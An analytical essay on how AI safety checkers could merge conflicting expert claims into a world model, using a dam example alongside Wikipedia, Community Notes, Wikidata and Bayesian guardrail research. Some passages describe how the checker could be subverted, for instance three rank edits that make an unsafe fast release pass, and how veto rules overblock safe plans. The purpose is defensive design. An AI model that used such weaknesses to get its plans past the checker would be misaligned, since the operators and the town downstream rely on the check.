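Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee could ban C for faking a photograph of a crack, but it wouldn't rule on whether the gate is cracked. Nobody on Wikipedia has the final word on content, and editors can reopen a closed question. A store for world models could usefully keep disputes about conduct separate from disputes about content too, since checking whether a contributor forged a test report takes different people and evidence from checking whether a gate will hold. But it would also need someone with the authority to settle questions of content before the storm arrives.

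### From facts to sources

Wikipedia's content policies turn a factual dispute, such as whether a gate is cracked, into questions that people who know nothing about gates can discuss. Verifiability requires that readers can check a claim against a reliable published source. Neutral point of view requires an article to give each view due weight, meaning space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Consensus means that the person closing a discussion should weigh the arguments under these policies instead of counting votes.

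For the dam, these rules would favour the wrong expert. A can cite last year's survey if it was published, but Wikipedia would treat B's observation of the spillway this morning as original research and exclude it until a reliable source reported it. That is sensible for an encyclopedia with anonymous contributors. A world model needs the recent observation, so its store should accept a signed inspection report as a source if the signer's identity can be verified.

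Due weight has a similar weakness. Fifty documents that repeat one survey can make its conclusion look prominent, while the only engineer who has seen the crack hasn't published anything.

Editors can also avoid a verdict by attributing each view, as in "A survey last year found the gate sound, but C disputes this." A and C can both accept that sentence. A formal model could similarly store "A reports g" and "C reports not-g", which don't contradict each other. But these facts imply nothing about the river, so a checker can't use either report until the model has a rule for getting from "C reports not-g" to not-g. Choosing that rule is the original merging problem.

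The policies could still help by narrowing the list of versions. Suppose reviewers first discard any claim without adequate evidence, and the checker then requires a plan to be safe under every remaining version. A contributor could no longer block a release just by typing "the gate is cracked". If C had only a hunch, reviewers would discard C's version, but B's inspection would still block the fast release.

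### Who wins an edit war

Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, measured conflict in the English Wikipedia as it stood in January 2010. They set aside articles with fewer than 1,000 characters or fewer than 100 edits, which left about 223,000 of the original 3.2 million. They then looked for mutual reverts, in which two editors each undo the other's work, and gave each remaining article a score:

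M = E × Σ min(N₁, N₂)

The sum runs over the mutual reverts, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of edits the two opponents have made to the article, and E is the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts. A mutual revert between a vandal with 2 edits and a regular with 500 adds 2 to the sum, while one between regulars with 300 and 500 edits adds 300. The researchers left out the most active pair of opponents so that a private feud wouldn't count as a controversy.

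About 12,000 articles scored above 1,000, the level at which human judges generally agreed that an article was controversial. That is less than 1% of the original 3.2 million. Fewer than 100 scored above a million. The controversial articles followed three patterns, for which *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) gives examples:

- One period of fighting and then consensus, as in the article on the bombing of Dresden.
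- Alternating war and peace, as in the article on Japan, where new events restart old arguments.
- War without end, as in the article on anarchism.

"Consensus" here means only that the score stopped rising, which would also happen if one side gave up, and that seems to be common. Yasseri and colleagues read many talk pages and reported that "debates rarely conclude on the basis of merit", and that most ended through outside intervention, exhaustion or one side's greater numbers. They didn't count these outcomes, but their impression fits their finding that in many articles five pairs of opponents accounted for more than half of the conflict. An engineer who also has to run a dam has less time to keep arguing than someone a company pays to do it.

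Persistent editors also dominate the debates about which articles to delete. Mayfield and Black found that 1,218 of the more than 160,000 participants had written over half of the comments. The first comment helped predict the outcome, perhaps because later participants tended to follow it.

Disputes on Wikipedia can restart after editors settle them. In a sample of 44 articles about solid facts and concepts, Yasseri and colleagues found that a new conflict began about once every 1,300 edits. They suggest that newcomers who dislike the agreed text may be enough to restart a dispute. A large team of AI agents might make 1,300 edits in an afternoon, so a store for world models should probably keep each ruling and its evidence next to the claim, and require new evidence to reopen the ruling.

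### Requests for comment that nobody closes

A request for comment is meant to bring in people who have no stake in the dispute. Jane Im released data on 7,316 requests from seven years of the English Wikipedia in *rfc.sql* (2018), and she and her colleagues interviewed ten people who often close them. About 57% of the requests were formally closed, according to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*. Some of the others ended informally because nearly everyone agreed, but about a third of all requests were never resolved.

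The researchers found several reasons why requests went stale. Some opened with an unclear or deliberately biased question, some filled up with bickering until the thread was too long for anyone to want to read, and some covered topics too obscure to interest outsiders. A program trained on the data could predict with about 75% accuracy whether a request would go stale, and it was nearly as accurate one week after the request opened as it was later. A store for world models could use similar predictions to send a neglected dispute to a named engineer.

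The noticeboard has an even lower success rate. De Kock and Vlachos counted 2,520 cases up to mid-2020, of which 237 ended in success and 149 in failure. The other 85% closed without a result, often because the editors hadn't tried the earlier steps.

When a discussion on Wikipedia reaches no consensus, the older text usually stays. That is mostly harmless in an encyclopedia. Under the same rule, the dam model would keep an existing claim that "the gate holds" even if C, an expert, had disputed it and nobody had defended it. When a checker uses claims to approve plans, it looks safer for the checker to ignore a disputed claim until somebody closes the dispute.

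Thirty days is also far too slow for a storm, and a committee isn't necessarily faster. The Spanish Wikipedia's arbitration committee took an average of 44 days to close a case, with a median of about 24, according to *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (2014). The community voted to dissolve the committee in 2009 because it had resolved too few conflicts to justify its existence.

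A neutral closer may not understand the dispute. A longer discussion among generalists probably wouldn't have caught the faulty mapping between the two engineers' meanings of "safe load". It would be better to divide the closer's job. A program can check the constraints and list the new conclusions, a generalist can check that the cited report contains the claim, and an engineer from another dam can judge whether the claim makes sense.

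### Politically mixed groups

Disagreement can also improve an article. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how much text the editor had added to articles on American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured how mixed a group of editors was by the variance of its members' scores, and rated each article's quality with a machine-learning model.

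Mixed groups wrote better articles on politics, social issues and science, even after the researchers controlled for article length, number of edits and several other factors. A one-unit increase in variance multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19 for politics and by about 2 for social issues and science.

The figure of 19 is for a one-unit increase in variance, which is the difference between a group that agrees completely and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the effect is proportional, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12% for politics and 3% for the other two fields. The study is correlational, and its quality model measured features of the text, not whether the claims were true. Among the 28 survey respondents in the comparison, the political scale had a correlation of only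 0.35 with self-reported party identification.

The talk pages suggest how mixed groups might produce better articles. Their members argued at greater length about fewer subjects, had fewer hostile flare-ups, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, so the policies may be part of the reason disagreement helped. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the Wikipedias in Serbo-Croatian languages. A group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian edition for years. The Serbian edition had editors with opposing politics, which the study treats as a strength. For a dam, the equivalent would be a panel with engineers from the electricity company and engineers chosen by the town downstream.

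### When AI systems write the contributions

Procedures that rely on volunteers assume that a bad edit takes about as much work to write as to remove, but language models have made bad edits easier to write. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that in early March 2026 a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, pointed out that such an agent can run all day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person can.

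The best measurements come from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its courses through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release, and about half the staff spent a month checking them. Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two thirds failed verification, meaning the cited source was real and relevant but didn't contain the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

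Most of the text looked acceptable until someone opened the sources. In *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, the Taiwanese journalist 林承志 (2026) gives the example of an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real French and German documents. Both were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

Wikipedia's editors tightened the rules on AI-generated text in stages. Several early proposals failed because people found each draft too vague or too rigid, although they agreed that something had to change, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). In November 2025, the English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026, editors extended it to generating or rewriting any article text.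 The vote was 40 to 2, according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still use a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, as long as the model adds no content.

A separate rule lets administrators quickly delete pages with clear signs of unreviewed machine writing, but a high detector score isn't enough by itself. Wiki Education also tried early warnings, emailing participants whose practice exercises Pangram had flagged. Only 5% of its autumn 2025 participants went on to trigger an alert on a live article, compared with the roughly 25% that staff had expected from the earlier trend. This is encouraging, but there was no control group.

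Models still had this problem in 2026. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a September 2026 panel at which the organisation's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Ross added that fluent text also removes a signal editors used to rely on when deciding whom to trust.

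Dalrymple's former programme can't copy the ban, because Ammann expects AI agents to be the main users of its store, but it can learn from the failures. A real document in a provenance field shows very little until someone has compared it with the claim. Some of this checking is easier for a formal model than for an encyclopedia. If an agent adds "the gate's capacity is 550 cubic metres a second" and cites a test log, a program can look up the number in the log, but it can't check as easily whether the log describes the right gate.

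### Requiring agreement across a divide

Closers have to judge for themselves whether support for a claim is broad or comes from one faction. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, automates that judgement. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. An early version published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that a large or well-organised faction could exploit.

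Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, a bridging algorithm, which rewards notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts user u's rating of note n as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generously the user rates notes, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The program estimates all of these from the ratings, so users don't have to report their politics. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that shared viewpoints don't explain. X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

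Suppose 900 raters have viewpoint +1, 100 have viewpoint −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.5. If the larger camp unanimously likes a note and the smaller camp unanimously dislikes it, 90% of its ratings are "helpful", so it passes the old rule. The new formula fits these ratings with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0, and the note stays hidden. If 92% of each camp likes another note, fₙ is 0 and iₙ is 0.42, so X can publish it. (The real system also adds small penalties that pull the estimates towards zero.)

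In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that people with varied politics considered the selected notes helpful, and that they improved readers' understanding of misleading posts. On the live site, people who saw the notes were significantly less likely to share the posts. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compared ratings from before and after the algorithm's introduction in March 2022. Contributors and notes became less divided, but the notes' estimated helpfulness didn't change significantly. Other changes during the same period could also have affected these results.

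The algorithm accounts only for the divide it was built to measure. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely split people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second scale, but 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them. They also cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

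Three experts produce far too few ratings to fit such a model, but the operators could specify the camps themselves. For example, the electricity company and the town downstream could each appoint a panel, and a claim would enter the world model only if a majority of each panel accepted it. The company could then no longer add "a fast release is safe" by outvoting everyone else.

However, the rule doesn't prevent the discursive dilemma. If each panel has one member who agrees with A, one with B and one with C, both panels accept g and s but reject r, and the checker would derive r anyway. The panels should therefore vote on whole versions of the model, or on r as well as its premises, with the checker blocking the release if either panel rejects r.

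The operators also should not require both panels to agree before a warning enters the model. Just as hiding a note leaves a misleading post uncorrected, hiding a report of a crack could leave the checker relying on a broken gate. If the company's panel could keep "the gate is cracked" out of the model by voting against it, the rule would protect the company instead of the town. It makes more sense to require both panels' agreement for claims that help a plan pass, and to let a well-documented warning from either panel stop the plan.

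## Wikidata: rival statements with sources and ranks

Wikipedia's editors can often settle a dispute with a sentence that reports both views. Editors of Wikidata, the database volunteers have built alongside Wikipedia since 2012, can't do this because it stores data, not prose. Denny Vrandečić, one of its designers, gave the example of Kosovo in an essay on Wikimedia Deutschland's blog. An article can describe the dispute over whether Kosovo is a state, but a simple database can only record yes or no. Wikidata therefore allows contradictory statements, each with its own sources, and readers decide which sources to trust.

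### One painting, two painters

Each Wikidata item describes one thing, such as a person, a city or a painting. An item contains statements, and a statement can have four parts:

- a property and its value, such as "creator: Raphael"
- qualifiers, which add context, such as a date or the word "possibly"
- references, which identify the sources
- a rank, which is normal unless an editor changes it to preferred or deprecated

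Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* reserves the preferred rank for the most current value or the one that best represents consensus. The deprecated rank is for errors and discarded theories. A value that used to be true, such as a city's population in 2012, keeps its normal rank and gets a date.

*On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* gives a real example, the painting "Madonna with the Blue Diadem". Its item has two rival creators, Raphael with normal rank and Gianfrancesco Penni with preferred rank. Anyone can ask who painted it in two ways (real queries use identification numbers in place of the names here):

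```
SELECT ?artist { painting wdt:creator ?artist }

SELECT ?artist ?rank { painting p:creator ?statement .
  ?statement ps:creator ?artist ; wikibase:rank ?rank }
```

The first query returns only Penni. The second returns both painters with their ranks, and could also return the references.

The prefix "wdt:" in the first query selects what Wikidata calls truthy statements. For each property, these are the preferred values if there are any, and otherwise all the normal ones. Deprecated values are never included. The ranks therefore act as a merge decision that applies when someone reads the data and leaves the stored statements unchanged. As Vrandečić put it, editors now argue about what rank a statement should have rather than whether to include it.

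An edit to one statement can change whether a query returns another. If someone deleted the statement about Penni, the first query would return Raphael, even though nobody had found new evidence for him. A safety checker that used this view would need a fixed version of the data, for the same reason that it needs a cutoff for crack reports.

The truthy view also leaves out qualifiers and references. Wikidata describes a painting by Giacomo Balla as "possibly" part of a triptych. That statement has normal rank, so it appears in the truthy view, but without the "possibly". Losing a qualifier would be dangerous for the dam. If B entered "the gate holds" with the qualifier "at the normal water level", a checker using the truthy view would read only "the gate holds".

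### Constraints that only warn

Editors write constraints for properties, such as a rule that only certain kinds of item can have an occupation. There are about 30 types of constraint and three levels of strictness: mandatory, normal and suggested. None of them blocks an edit. The software saves a value that violates a constraint and shows the editor a warning, according to a developers' task on Wikimedia Phabricator. Wikidata's rule, quoted in slides from Data Quality Days (2022), is that constraints are "hints, not firm restrictions".

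Editors who upload data in bulk may not be warned when a new statement conflicts with an existing one. OpenRefine, a popular tool for bulk uploads, can't detect these conflicts because it checks a batch before it downloads the items' current content, as its *Quality assurance for Wikibase uploads* explains.

Anyone can create an item on Wikidata, but someone who wants a new property has to propose it for public discussion, and only administrators and a small group of trusted users can create it. A store for world models could sensibly do the same, since a badly defined term such as "safe load" can mislead everyone who uses it.

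The "single best value" constraint pushes editors to settle disputes by triggering a warning when a property has several values of normal rank and none is preferred. *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value* suggests that the editor choose the best statement "by your best judgment" and mark it as preferred. For the dam, this would invite a passing editor to decide whether the gate holds.

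### How often constraints fail

*A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) checked five types of constraint in data from around the start of 2021. The type constraint limits the kinds of item that can have a property. Of the statements it applied to, 0.08% violated it at the mandatory level, 0.76% at the normal level and 20% at the suggested level. So editors mostly followed the mandatory rules even though nothing forced them to.

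*Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) compared snapshots from 2019 and 2023 and found that violations of type constraints rose from 3.1 million to 34.3 million, while violations of the rule that a property should have only one value rose from 2.8 million to 95 million. Detailed checks on three other constraint types suggested that most new violations came from new constraints, not from worse data. For example, a new rule requiring website links to state the site's language created more than 1.8 million violations.

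*WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports about 6 million type violations in 2026. The totals depend heavily on which statements researchers count, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean that editors fixed most of the 34 million. Shenoy and colleagues, for instance, left out identifiers such as library catalogue numbers.

A constraint violation doesn't show that a statement is false. Peng and colleagues mention a warning about Max, an animal whose notable work is the film *The Mask*. The statement is true, but Wikidata lists Max as an "individual animal", a type that the constraint didn't include. Shenoy and colleagues found that every use of "towards", a property meant for transport stops, violated its constraint, often because editors had used it for the direction of blood flow in a vein.

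Editors often respond to violations by changing the rule. Ferranti and colleagues linked 73% of the single-value violations that disappeared between 2019 and 2023 to the deletion of the constraint. This is reasonable when the rule is wrong, but it would be alarming if engineers deleted "at least one gate must stay usable" from a safety model because it produced too many warnings. Deleting a constraint should therefore need more approval than adding a fact.

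Making every constraint binding could also discard true facts. Peng and colleagues used language models to clean up Wikidata's classes and constraints, then removed every fact that still violated a type constraint. About 30 million of 450 million facts, or 7%, were removed because of missing or incorrect types. If the store rejected C's report of a crack because C had chosen the wrong category for the gate, the safety checker might approve a release that it should have blocked.

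### How contributors use ranks and references

Deprecation is meant to preserve rejected claims, partly so that other people don't add them again, but editors delete statements far more often than they deprecate them. Shenoy and colleagues found 10 million deprecated statements in the data from early 2021, and 76.5 million that editors had permanently removed since 2014. About a quarter of the removals came from merging duplicate items, which had nothing to do with disputes. About 90% of the deprecated statements used five properties, four of them astronomical measurements such as a star's distance from Earth.

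Most rank changes come without an explanation. In *WiDiff*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) extracted Wikidata's edit history of 2.3 billion revisions up to June 2025 and studied the 31 million most actively edited items outside astronomy and scholarly publishing.

| | Deprecated rank | Preferred rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a stated reason | 35% | 4% |
| Most common reason | An identifier now redirects elsewhere (19%) | Most precise value (62%) |
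| Share of changes made by bots | 21% | 58% |
| Share of changes reverted within four weeks | 0.14% | 0.07% |

Cortés and colleagues take the low reversion rate as a sign that the changes are reliable. It could also mean that few people check them. One editor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that ranks are hard to see, and that most new users overlook them and delete statements they should have deprecated.

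Contributors also seem to leave many disagreements out. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* found that only 0.4% of visual artworks in Wikidata had a recorded dispute about who made them, compared with 8.5% in a Dutch catalogue of art. The study suggests that the procedures for recording doubt are too confusing; contributors had used 588 different values to explain why a statement was deprecated. A store that allows experts to record disagreement may therefore still make claims look more certain than the experts think they are.

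References are often missing too. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) found 53 statements on the item for Václav Havel, the former Czech president, that lacked a required reference. Other statements have references that only name Wikipedia or a sister project as the origin of the data, which doesn't meet Wikidata's sourcing policy. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring item quality, ignores these references for that reason.

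Vandalism is a separate problem. Researchers released a dataset of it in 2015, and programs to detect it followed. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a 2016 program that used 47 features of an edit and its author, based mainly on what Wikidata's volunteer patrollers looked for. Such programs should catch an insult in a politician's entry, but they seem less likely to catch an established user who marks "the gate holds" as preferred, because this looks like an ordinary edit.

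### Few administrators and many bots

In mid-2026, Wikidata had about 122 million items but only 66 administrators, or one for every 1.8 million items, according to Wikipedia's statistics. Cortés and colleagues report between 300 and 1,100 edits a minute. Contributors who lose an argument may have nowhere to appeal. In interviews for *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025), some librarians and other information professionals described conflicts with editors who had different standards, and one said "there's no recourse really".

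Wikidata controls bots more tightly than it controls human editors, because bot operators ask the community's permission for each task. Its weekly summaries listed a request in January 2026 for a bot to write descriptions of items from their statements, and another in March for a bot to remove references to Wikipedia articles that no longer existed. Permission for each task would also suit AI agents in a store for world models. An agent could be allowed to add sensor readings, for example, but not to change ranks.

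Wikidata's size has also forced a change in how people query it. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reported in February that items about scholarly articles, which make up about a third of Wikidata, are now separate from the main graph, so a query that needs both parts has to combine them. If a world model's evidence were stored apart from its claims in this way, a checker that queried only the claims could miss that an inspection report had been withdrawn.

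### The dam as a Wikidata item

Suppose the operators use Wikidata's software for their own store and enter the three experts' claims about the dam. If two experts give the same value, their claims become one statement with two references.

| Property | Value | References | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | Holds | A, B | Normal |
| Gate | Fails | C | Normal |
| Spillway | Clear | A, C | Normal |
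| Spillway | Blocked | B | Normal |
| Fast release | Safe | A | Normal |
| Fast release | Unsafe | B, C | Normal |

The full view returns all six statements with their references. A program can use the references to reconstruct each expert's version, (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and then apply whatever merge rule the operators choose. It could also read from them that A relied on last year's survey and that B inspected the spillway this morning.

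The ranks determine what the truthy view returns. The results below are for a checker that uses classical logic and has the dam's constraint as an axiom.

| Statements with preferred rank | Truthy view | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Both values of every property | Contradiction, so every plan passes |
| The value with more references for each property | Holds, clear, unsafe | Violates the constraint, so every plan passes |
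| Blocked, unsafe | Holds and fails, blocked, unsafe | Contradiction about the gate, so every plan passes |
| Holds, clear, safe | A's version | The fast release passes |
| Gate unknown, blocked, unsafe | Gate unknown, blocked, unsafe | The fast release fails |

The third row shows that settling part of a dispute isn't enough. The fourth needs only three edits, which an employee of the company that sells the dam's electricity could make in a minute. Under Wikidata's rules, ranks should express consensus, not an editor's own view, but the software doesn't enforce this. The operators would have to limit who can change the rank of a safety-critical claim and require a reason for each change.

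The last row uses a Wikidata feature for recording that a value exists but is unknown. Giving this statement the preferred rank hides both "holds" and "fails" from the truthy view without deleting either. It would be safer still if a checker treated a property as unknown by default whenever its best-ranked values conflicted. Wikidata returns all the best-ranked values by default, which is fine for the names of Barack Obama's daughters, since both are correct, but not for the condition of a gate, which can't both hold and fail.

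Wikidata's constraints wouldn't prevent any of these results. They also can't easily express the dam's own constraint, that g and s together imply r. None of the 13 constraint types that Ferranti and colleagues formalised can state it. One type allows a property to require another property with a particular value. If the store had a property used only for dams where a fast release is safe, that property could require "gate: holds". But the check looks only for the required value, so it would pass even if "gate: fails" were also listed. An editor could write a custom query to find violations, but the query would only report them.

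Wikidata also doesn't draw conclusions from its statements, so contradictions inside it are mostly harmless. But someone has to enter r by hand, and r doesn't change when g or s does. An item can include a formula for people to read, such as one that relates the gate's opening to the river level, but the database doesn't calculate anything with it. A store for world models would therefore have to keep its equations in another system and give that system the experts' claims as inputs. That system should read the full view, because the truthy view omits the conditions attached to each claim, leaving the equations unable to use them.

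## Approving an AI's actions while experts still disagree

A system that reads the full record receives three versions of the dam, but it may never have to choose between them. The safety checker only has to decide whether a particular plan is acceptable, and some plans are acceptable in all three. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a guarantee to rest on one world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. They suggest using sets for human behaviour, which is hard to model both accurately and intelligibly. The checker would then have to show that a plan is safe for every behaviour in the set.

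### Four rules for approving a plan

The experts' original versions contain only yes-or-no verdicts. To include rules that need probabilities, suppose each expert is 95% sure of each verdict on the gate and the spillway, and treats the two as independent. The operators could use any of these rules:

- Every version. The plan must be safe in every version the store retains.
- Weighted share. The plan must be safe in versions that hold at least 60% of the total weight. Here the weights are equal.
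- Pooled risk. The linear average of the experts' risks must be at most 4%.
- Worst-case risk. The highest risk that any expert gives must be at most 4%.

The table applies them to four plans, assuming that repairs always succeed. A slow release needs only one working outlet.

| Plan | Safe in | Every version | Weighted share | Pooled risk | Worst-case risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
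| Fast release now | A | Blocked | Blocked | 67%, blocked | 95%, blocked |
| Clear the spillway, then a fast release | A, B | Blocked | Approved | 35%, blocked | 95%, blocked |
| Slow release through whichever outlet works | A, B, C | Approved | Approved | 3.3%, approved | 4.8%, blocked |
| Clear the spillway and repair the gate, then a fast release | A, B, C | Approved | Approved | 0%, approved | 0%, approved |

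The share rule approves a fast release through a gate that C expects to give way. It counts C's objection but not what would happen if C were right, so it seems the worst of the four for a safety checker. The every-version rule does not account for how sure the experts are. It approves the slow release even though B and C each leave a 4.8% chance that neither outlet works. If "safe" meant "a risk of at most 4% according to that expert", this rule would be the same as the worst-case rule.

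The AI also has to submit one plan for all the versions. "Release slowly through the gate" fails in C's version, and "release slowly through the spillway" fails in B's. Each expert's version has a safe slow release, but the checker can approve a slow release only if the plan includes finding out which outlet works.

### Sets of probabilities

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, according to *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026). "Convex" means the set contains every weighted average of its members. People use such sets to represent Knightian uncertainty, which is ambiguity that can't itself be given a probability. The dam's operators could decline to say how likely each expert is to be right and instead keep every possible weighting of the three.

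A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a plan that passes the worst-case rule also passes under a linear pool with any weights. The operators then don't have to agree on whom to trust most, but they still have to decide whose opinions to include.

They also have to build the set carefully. If the store keeps each expert's opinion whole, the worst-case risk of a slow release is 4.8%. If it records only that the gate's chance of holding is between 5% and 95%, and the same for the spillway, the set includes the case where both are at 5%, and the worst-case risk becomes 90%, which no expert believes. Splitting the experts' versions into separate claims caused the same problem with repairs.

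In a 2026 thesis, Ammann calls for modelling languages that can express both Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. The thesis lists "imprecise probabilistic models" as a step beyond ordinary probabilistic ones. In a dam model, the chance of rain tonight could be a single number, while the gate's behaviour under an untested load could be a range. The order in which a program combines two parts of such models can change the resulting credal set, which is the set of probability distributions considered possible. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* names each source of Knightian uncertainty, and the order doesn't matter when the two parts share no names.

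### A cautious bound that learns from data

The worst-case rule gives every expert a veto, however badly their past predictions have failed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for a cautious rule that ignores theories the data have discredited. They imagine a committee whose members' theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If every member gets an equal vote, the others may overrule the one who is right. Following whoever predicts the most harm never understates the risk, but can badly overstate it.

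Their rule starts from each theory's posterior, which is its probability given the data so far:

1. Rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.
4. Reject the action if that probability is above the limit.

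If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the figure from step 3, however long the system runs. This holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. The combined posterior in step 2 can't be more than 1, so the true theory is never excluded.

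In the dam example, suppose the four states that meet the constraint start at 25% each and δ is 5%. Then α must be below 0.0125, so we use 0.012. If the evidence moves A's version to 70%, B's to 25%, C's to 4% and "both have failed" to 1%, the rule keeps the experts' three versions and drops "both have failed". It approves the slow release but blocks the plan to clear only the spillway, because C's version is still plausible enough to keep.

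A large world model would have far more than four possible states. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below 0.00000005, and the rule would keep almost every theory that the data hadn't practically ruled out. Bengio and colleagues also have a simpler bound for independent samples from one fixed source, but it holds only after enough data, and nobody can say how much is enough. Dam inspections aren't such samples, because engineers inspect when they are worried.

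Both results assume that the true theory is among those considered, with a prior above zero, and that someone can compute the posteriors. Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. With α close to 1, the rule rarely rejected an action and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

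Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action. Twenty-five actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A limit of one in a million per plan adds up to about 1% over ten thousand plans, which a busy AI could submit in a short time. Operators therefore also need a limit on the total risk.

#### Later versions of the guardrail

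*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the same caution to the specification. Its guardrail can block an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. This protects against a careless definition of "harm", but it also creates more grounds for blocking actions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that treats most documents as records of what someone claimed. The predictor takes "C reports that the gate is cracked" as data and estimates whether the gate is cracked. This is one way to get from an expert's report to a fact, and it means that contradictory experts don't produce a contradictory model. But the safety argument holds relative to the predictor's posterior, not to reality, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes due to missing data, such as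 missing a crack that nobody has reported.

### The price of unanimity

Suppose 20 models each wrongly reject 5% of safe plans, independently of one another. If a plan has to pass all of them, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of safe plans will be approved. With 100 models, about 0.6% would be. If the models all made the same mistakes, 95% would be approved, but 20 models would then add little over one.

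*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that blocking some permissible outputs can be unavoidable if every forbidden one must be blocked. For a language model that can produce any text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide which is which. If no such algorithm exists for a policy, any program that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permissible ones. The proof doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

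The operators could ignore up to two objections, which would let about 92% of safe plans through. This is reasonable if objections are mostly noise, but dangerous if the only objection comes from the model of the one engineer who has seen the crack, because the rule would ignore it. A better approach is to reduce pointless vetoes.

#### Conflicts that don't affect the plan

A certificate is valid in every retained version if it relies only on undisputed claims, which a program can check by listing the proof's axioms. If the proof relies on a few disputed claims, the program can try every combination of answers. Three yes-or-no disputes need at most eight checks, however many other disputes the model contains.

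The undisputed claims must include claims that one thing has no effect on another. A proof that a pump schedule is harmless might never mention the gate but still assume that the gate doesn't affect the pumps. If an expert disputes that assumption, the dispute affects the plan. Causal decomposition helps because it shows which blocks can influence the outcome.

#### Which disagreement to settle first

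An inspection is worth making only if its result could change the verdict. Under the every-version rule, inspecting only the gate or only the spillway could not change the verdict on the slow release, because every version consistent with the result would still have a working outlet.

The fast release needs both the spillway and the gate to work, so the operators should start with the inspection that is likely to rule it out sooner. In the cautious-bound example, the spillway has a 26% chance of being blocked and the gate a 5% chance of having failed. Suppose the spillway takes one hour to inspect and the gate takes six. Starting with the spillway takes 1 + 0.74 × 6, or about 5.4 hours on average, because the operators can skip the gate if the spillway is blocked. Starting with the gate takes about 7 hours on average.

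A program that valued each inspection separately could miss this plan, because good results for both the spillway and the gate are enough to approve the release, but a good result for only one is not.

#### More evidence to remove a hazard than to add one

Let K be the harm of wrongly approving a release divided by the harm of wrongly refusing it. Refusing is better when the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + K). If K is 99, the threshold is 1%, and a fairly weak report of a cracked gate can push the risk above it. If the report raises the chance of a crack to 50%, bringing the risk back down to 1% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the gate is sound as if it is cracked.

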